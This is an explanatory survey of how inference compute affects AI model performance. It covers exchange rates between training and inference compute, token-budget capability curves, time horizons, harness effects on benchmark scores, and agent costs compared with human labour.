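In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* updated the measure by fitting an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. Based on this curve, it estimated that GPT-4o, the probable starting point for o1, would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond. With other pairs of models and two mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about 10. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

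A second comparison helps separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and Epoch AI assumes that it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would combine a factor of about 3 from each. The separation isn't clean, because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

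The gain from reasoning was broader than the gains from many earlier enhancements. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement, and most improved by more than five points. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing a photograph's location. But most benchmark questions have answers that are easy to check, so this sample probably overstates how widely reasoning helps in ordinary work.

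Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. Developers hadn't confirmed which older model each model came from, few scores were available for fitting the curves, and some models' training data may have included test questions. The method also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other training improvements developers made over the same period.

A more basic objection is that some of these changes can't be meaningfully expressed in units of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from verifiable rewards among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", although it accepts that they are important. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, since they decline to calculate a gain when no model could do a task without the enhancement. The factor has a clear meaning if a larger model without reasoning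 training could reach the same score, but otherwise it only describes how far someone extended a curve. Epoch AI makes the related point that its own largest estimates imply training runs that would need more text than exists.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens and improved its performance about as much as tripling its training compute would have. Researchers had found similar trade-offs between training compute and the compute used to run a model well before reasoning models existed.

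In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and uses a tree search to look ahead before each move. A larger search takes more inference compute. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and found that each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in inference compute.

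Jones had not expected training and search to substitute for each other so easily, because searching before one move takes far less compute than training. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all the positions it might encounter.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for similar exchanges elsewhere. They estimated how much more inference compute a model would need to perform as well as one with more training:

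| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need particular facts or skills | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or divide into easier parts | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many permitted attempts | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

They had little confidence in the last row, which came from extending a curve over twice the range of their data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, it could save at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and doing so took about 28 times the inference compute.

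The rate also changes with skill. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments, and found that weak players needed about 40 times the inference compute to cut training compute by a factor of 10, while strong players needed only about 13 times as much to cut it by a factor of 40. At perfect play, inference compute could not replace training compute, because both a well-trained network and a large search were necessary. Villalobos and Atkinson expect techniques to combine well only if they work in different ways, and think that combinations could usually cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

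In the Forethought essay, Ord summarises this work and Jones's as showing that ten times the inference compute is often worth about 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with a tenth of the compute and makes up for it with 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on every task. This saves compute overall only if running the larger model over its whole life would have taken less than about 1% to 10% of its training compute. Popular models use far more than that, so the exchange would increase their total compute. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to sell versions that are cheap to run, and to keep more capable, expensive ones for internal use or a few customers.

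### A small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the exchange on 500 MATH problems with Google's language model PaLM 2-S*. They fine-tuned versions of the model to revise its own answers and to judge the steps in a solution, because the original did neither well. They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once.

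To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total compute for training and use. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train on the same text and 14 times as much per token to run, and the small model can spend the difference on extra tokens. With 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for use, the small model's allowance for each question grows by a factor of

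14 + 39 × (training tokens / tokens generated in use)

where the tokens generated in use are those that the larger model would produce over its lifetime.

| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens | Small model's allowance per question |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 404 times as many tokens |
| Equal | 53 times |
| Ten times | 18 times |

A model that few people use can therefore think much longer about each question than a popular one, for the same total compute.

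When use was light, the small model often beat the larger one on easy and intermediate problems, and in some conditions on hard ones. As use became heavier, the small model kept its advantage on easy problems, but the larger model did better on harder ones. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little at any budget, and more pre-training was a better use of compute. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore above 14 on some problems and close to 1 on others in the same benchmark, which an average would not show.

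Snell and colleagues also found that the best use of the extra compute depended on how hard the problem was. On easier problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track, it helped to revise the answer repeatedly. Harder problems needed several independent attempts or a search through different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty worked as well as ordinary best-of-n sampling while using about a quarter of the compute. But to sort the problems, they first drew 2,048 answers to each one, and they left that compute out of the comparison.

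Later experiments support the finding that the gains depend on difficulty and method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, but the best strategy varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No strategy was best in every case, but the best result from any of them kept improving as the compute budget grew.

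### An exchange rate for current models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on public test results and estimates of training compute. The best models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

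Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. That is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Counting tokens ignores the size of the models. If the models with less training were smaller, as seems likely, each of their tokens took less computation and the true exchange rate was more favourable than 14 to 1. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, so training compute wasn't the only difference.

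A comparison of two OpenAI models, released together, shows how much the rate varies between tasks. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, where the smaller one could not make up for having less training by generating more tokens.

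## Performance as a curve: how the budget changes measured ability

Anyone who tests an AI model has to limit how many tokens it can use. If the model has not found an answer when it reaches the limit, the attempt counts as a failure, so a different limit can produce a different score. A capability curve shows the model's score at every limit up to the largest one tested, usually with tokens on a logarithmic axis.

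Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 200,000, 900,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The model scores 40% with a limit of one million tokens and 80% with a limit of ten million. A tester who stops at one million can't distinguish the two attempts that needed more tokens from the one that would have failed anyway. If the success rate is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

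In a note on ways of measuring ability, METR (2026) says a single score is enough if the curve flattens at a modest budget. If it doesn't, the tester also needs to report how quickly the score rises with the budget. Testers often read the score at a small budget from the early part of a long run, but an agent that expects to have a week may work differently from one that expects to have a day. Its progress after one day of a long run may therefore not match what it would have done under a one-day limit. METR doesn't know how large this effect is. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the agents received messages telling them how many tokens they had left.

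### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how performance changed with the token budget. They ran six models on five benchmarks under the same conditions. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. They also included AISI's existing results from two sets of cybersecurity exercises, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per attempt.

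In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from there. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on medical questions, how many marks it had earned). In the other half, it received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. The software ended an attempt early if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

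The table shows the average gain on each benchmark when the limit is raised from its usual level to the extended one. Where published tests use different limits, the upper end of their usual range is taken as the usual level. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the limit to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
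|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

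Scores on TerminalBench rose little because the extended limit was only slightly above the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached the extended limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Extra tokens do help with software, but published tests with higher token limits already captured most of the gain.

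The curve is much more clearly flat on HealthBench, where using 625 times as many tokens barely improved performance. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. But McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the scaffolding or automatic marking may have hidden improvements.

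The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks. The researchers used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 percentage points means solving about 1.4 more problems per attempt at the whole set. The gain also varied widely between models, and some of the newer models may have seen the problems during training.

### What the feedback adds

Telling a model that its answer was wrong made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25.2 points from the first submission to the best with feedback, and by 9.3 without it. Models that were told they were wrong kept trying new answers, and the average curve reached 90% of its total gain after 12 or 13 submissions. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether a model eventually succeeded. The results with feedback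 apply best to work that already has a reliable way to check answers.

Even the attempts without feedback are more favourable than ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model from the moment it first submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. A curve drawn this way can't fall, so it can't show the cases described earlier in which longer reasoning makes answers worse. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro.

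The researchers also recorded why attempts ended. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts without feedback stopped because the model kept giving equivalent answers. These attempts ended with tokens left, so a higher limit alone would not have helped. On TerminalBench, over a third of the unsuccessful attempts used up the budget.

### Harder tasks, steadier success or fewer tokens

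A newer model can have a higher curve for different reasons, so McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, and this could hide an improvement in efficiency. The overall pattern was similar on just the tasks that every model could solve.

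If newer models were only more efficient, a user could get the same results from an older model by paying for more tokens. The curve would move to the left without changing shape, and a single figure for the saving would describe the progress. But if a newer model also has greater reach, the older one may be unable to solve some of the same tasks at any affordable budget. AISI reports that, despite the average gains, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

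Models seem to have gained the ability to use large budgets fairly recently. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with Irregular, a security company. Earlier models usually soon stopped improving as the budget grew, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate.

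### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with ten million tokens can give them all to one attempt, or give one million to each of ten. Separate attempts help if the model sometimes starts badly and would do better starting over. But if a task takes at least two million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail, while the long one may succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same total budget, counting ten attempts as successful if any of them succeeded.

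| Benchmark | One attempt, full budget | Ten attempts sharing it | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Below the budget in the last column, one long attempt did better than ten short ones. The first two benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer without tools, so even a short attempt can be complete. The other three require the model to run programs, look at the results and build on earlier work. On those, ten attempts overtook one only near the largest budget tested, and then by only a few points. The comparison also favours the ten attempts because it leaves out the problem of choosing among them.

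Newer models gained less from fresh starts on all five benchmarks, although six models are too few to establish a trend. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even with the full budget of ten million tokens. Results from sampling thousands of short answers may therefore be a poor guide to how current agents should use a large budget on a long task.

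### How a token limit changes the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper of the same name, explains how METR first measured it. METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took between a couple of seconds and eight hours. It used the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task, then gave the same tasks to 12 models. The horizon comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the results:

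chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the formula gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and about a tenth if b is 0.6.

The token limit affects the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time people need for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needed millions, and a week's work needed billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore leaves most short tasks unaffected but stops the model before it can finish many long ones, which makes the horizon look shorter than it is. AISI's longest exercise would take an expert about 20 hours,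 and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

For its short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A twentyfold increase in the budget thus lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold.

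How large an increase the link between tokens and task length predicts depends on how one reads AISI's figures. AISI describes the link as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grew as that power of human time, a 40-hour task would need at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But the examples range from thousands of tokens to billions, a factor of at least 100,000. They fit better if human time grows as that power of tokens. A twentyfold budget would then let models complete tasks 8 to 20 times as long, slightly more than the measured increase in the horizon. The link also comes only from tasks that at least one model solved, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

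The token budget also affected the measured rate of progress. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every five months at the smaller limit, it would double about every three months at the larger one. The trend was steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If every model's horizon had grown by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart would have moved up without getting steeper.

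Forecasters who extend a trend in time horizons therefore need to know which limit the testers used. They also can't assume that AISI's 60% applies elsewhere, because it comes from one field and a few leading models.

### Limits of the time horizon

METR tries to give models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. If it does, the score no longer depends on the exact budget, but METR acknowledges that a plateau score has no clear meaning when the success rate keeps rising with more tokens.

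A low token limit is sometimes useful. According to METR, AISI explained in an earlier post that it could not calculate a time horizon without the 2.5-million-token cap because models succeeded too often. A horizon measured at a much larger budget may therefore depend on only a few tasks that are still hard.

METR has the same difficulty with its own tasks. A defender of METR's work, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post criticising the measure, agreed that METR had too few long tasks and could not accurately measure the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. When few tasks remain difficult, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Changing the tasks also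 shifted the estimates, although METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that most stayed within the earlier margins of error.

At the other end of the curve, a model has to answer without writing any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes under this condition, and that the horizon of frontier models without written reasoning had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from those in METR's and AISI's tests, so the gap between this horizon of minutes and their horizons of hours isn't a clean measure of what reasoning adds. But the gap does show that a horizon means little without a description of what the model could do before answering.

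### Improvement beyond the training length

During reinforcement learning, developers limit how much compute a model can use on each task. A model trained on reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens might improve with longer chains only up to that length, or it might still be improving at a million tokens. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second case compute extrapolation.

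Measuring compute extrapolation requires a reference point for the compute used per task in training. Tillman uses N, defined so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N. Compute extrapolation is any improvement from using the same method with more than N on a task. The largest amount used on any training task would be a poor reference point, because a single unusually long task could raise it without teaching the model much.

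Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

slope = (actual score − score at N) / (predicted score − score at N)

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50% at that length, and its score had been rising by ten points with each tenfold increase in tokens. That trend predicts a score of 60% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 56%, its slope at a million tokens is 0.6, because it gained six of the predicted ten points. If it stops improving at two million tokens, its ceiling is 20, because two million is 20 times N. Tillman expects the slope to fall as a model goes further past N, and thinks that some methods may have extremely high ceilings or none at all.

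Tillman sees good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not reason usefully at lengths beyond those used in training. He thinks laboratories began to master this extrapolation only in the year before his essay appeared in November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. But developers rarely publish how much compute they use on each training task, so outsiders usually can't calculate N or confirm that a model has exceeded it.

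The tests by AISI and Irregular fit his timing, since models began to benefit from much larger budgets in November 2025. But they aren't direct evidence of extrapolation, because they compare those budgets with the usual test limits, not with the lengths used in training. Developers might have started training on longer tasks, which could produce the same curve without extrapolation.

Whether the gains keep growing depends partly on whether models can extrapolate to tasks longer than those they were trained on. If a model can't, developers must train it on longer tasks before users can benefit from larger budgets, and reinforcement learning on long tasks is expensive. If it can, a model trained mostly on short tasks can gain new abilities when someone pays for a much longer run. Tillman expects better handling of long texts and systems with many cooperating agents to raise the performance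 curve's ceiling and make it steeper. He also thinks extrapolation makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for.

### The case for reporting curves

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide important trends in ability and safety. He proposed that testers plot performance against compute, and that developers' plans for handling dangerous capabilities account for realistic high-compute use. A low score at a small budget is poor evidence that a model is safe if an attacker can use more compute. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change a decision about risk.

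Drawing these curves is expensive mainly because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. One way to choose a limit is to compare the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure starts high because few short attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing is most economical at the limit where this figure is lowest, although a model may still solve more tasks at higher limits.

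AISI is trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but doesn't yet know how reliable these predictions can be. Until they are reliable, testers who want to know what a model can do at a large budget will usually have to run it at that budget.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

A curve also depends on the harness, or scaffolding, which is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

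The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress older material. The table gives the score and total cost for each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
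|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Changing the harness helped more than changing the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. On the games that both versions solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

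Higher scores did not cost more, either. In the standard harness, maximum effort gave the best result at about half the cost of no reasoning, probably because careful thought before each move prevented many wasted moves. The effort setting therefore does not measure the total budget, and a chart of these scores against cost would not look like an ordinary capability curve.

A fair comparison between models uses the same harness for each. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but by much less than those reports suggested.

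### Open problems at a fixed and an open budget

Mathematical research gives a clearer example of what models can do with a larger budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and all were unsolved as of August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so software could check every solution.

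Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money and different scaffolding. Counting all the attempts, it solved five:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
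| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the fixed limit would have excluded them all. Two of these problems also needed more than one attempt. The 3% score was therefore a lower bound, as Adamczewski and Bloom recognised when they called for a systematic study of larger budgets.

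However, the later attempts raised the total cost from about $20,000 for the original test to over $220,000. That is roughly $200,000 for three more solutions, although some of the money went on solving the first two problems again. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the official score at 3% because the later attempts varied in budget, scaffolding and number, so they don't form a proper curve.

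Even the official test had a problem with its budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The researchers later recalculated the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. But during the test, when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown that the money was about to run out. METR describes the same difficulty with using a longer run to estimate the result of a shorter one.

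Failure at these budgets also did not mean that the problems could not be solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them through a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

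## What the extra computation costs beside human labour

A few hundred dollars is a low price for settling a problem that mathematicians have left open for decades. In most jobs, though, an AI agent has to compete with people who can already do the work. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), suspects that the most capable agents are becoming less competitive. Together with an earlier essay, the argument runs as follows:

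1. To gain each equal step in performance, a user has to multiply spending.
2. The user pays that cost again on every task.
3. Once an agent costs as much as a person, an employer has little reason to buy more inference compute.
4. Practical use will therefore fall further and further behind the trend in what agents can do.

### Spending that multiplies and recurs

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord defends the first step. OpenAI's chart for o1 has the same logarithmic shape as Brown and colleagues' results for repeated sampling, so the chart alone can't show that o1 reasons more efficiently than a system that keeps trying. Ord guesses that o1 is more efficient. In a separate analysis, Ord found the same shape for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest MATH problems.

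The main example in the Forethought essay is the result of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1, but its best score cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. Ord assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips would together cut costs about fourfold a year, so the thousandfold gap would take five years to close. In April 2025, Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and presumed that the more expensive setting had risen to $30,000. At the same fourfold rate, that increase would add more than a year and a half to the five years.

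Developers can spread the cost of a training run over everyone who uses the model, but not the cost of a long answer, which serves only the person who asked for it. Ord thinks that reinforcement learning makes each answer more expensive, since its gains come largely through longer answers.

### The hourly cost of an agent

Ord compares agents with people by hourly cost, which he calculates by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $60 on a two-hour task costs $30 an hour, however quickly it works. METR had published a chart of time horizon against spending for several models, and Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. A 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before this point and by less than 1% after it. The saturation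 point is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour, so a 90-minute task cost about $180 with an engineer and $525 with o3, which would fail half the time.

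Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, although the correlation was weak at the sweet spots. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. The chart covered few models, and Ord did not plot their costs against release dates. METR also estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and its estimates may be several times too high. Some models submitted nothing until their budget was almost gone, so the earlier parts of their curves understate their progress.

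A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* raised a different objection. They read OpenAI as claiming that the value of AI's work grows exponentially along with its cost. That could justify very large bills for results that no person can produce, or produce in time. But if a person can do the same job just as well, the buyer won't pay much more than that person's wages, however valuable the result.

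### Larger tasks or a larger share of the wage

Ryan Greenblatt replied in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, that a week's work takes more tokens than an hour's work, just as it costs more in wages. He therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises as a share of what a person would cost.

Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $6, which is 5% of a worker's $120 hourly wage. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $48, that is still 5% of the $960 the worker would earn. Developers could repeat that step many times without making agents uneconomic. If the successor instead costs $480, the share rises to 50%, and one more doubling of the share would make it as expensive as the worker.

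Greenblatt expects a model's cost to stay roughly proportional to task length up to some point, then climb steeply. With better models, the cost stays proportional for longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 took this form, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he drew his curves from what he calls "fake data", so they only illustrate the hypothesis and aren't evidence for it.

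Ord's readings from METR's chart give one measurement of the steep part. They imply that running GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, or roughly ten times as much for each doubling of length. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest a gentler slope. Twenty times the tokens lengthened the time horizon six- or sevenfold, so each doubling took about three times the tokens, whereas it would take twice the tokens if token use rose in proportion to task length.

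Both cases count as inference scaling on Greenblatt's definition, but neither refutes him, because he expects steep costs near a model's limit. For work that is easy to check, he suggests that each doubling might take eight times the compute. He and Ord disagree about whether each new model handles longer tasks at the same share of the human wage. Ord's sweet spots are slight evidence that it doesn't, but they come from only a few curves with doubtful prices.

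Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so the cost of having a person answer them hardly changes, and a model that costs more to run costs a larger share of that amount. The table shows how fast scores improved among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, measured in log-odds, where 0 is a score of 50%, 1 is 73% and 2 is 88%.

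| Benchmark | Improvement per year | Improvement per year at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 1.1 | 0.89 |

Rising cost accounts for about half of the trend on the science questions, but less than a fifth of it on mathematics and software. Greenblatt's view fits the mathematics and software results better, though the software figures come from only 13 data points. The results also depend on which models are included. Among the seven that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend. None of these benchmarks tests whether agents can take on much longer tasks while their cost stays the same share of a human's wage.

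### Cheaper at any given level, dearer at the top

From the same data, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on mathematics and 4.7 on software. The 90% confidence interval for software runs from 0.7 to 32, so that cost might have risen. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition between sellers.

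Costs fell faster at higher levels of performance. They fell 31-fold a year in the top range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the bottom range. If costs on ARC-AGI also fell 31-fold a year, Ord's original thousandfold gap would close in two years instead of five.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of compute falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as much compute, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

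Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses falling prices to reply to Ord, whose analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached that score with 5 million in December 2025. Although GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, the cost of reaching the score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Developers reduce the cost partly through distillation, training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one.

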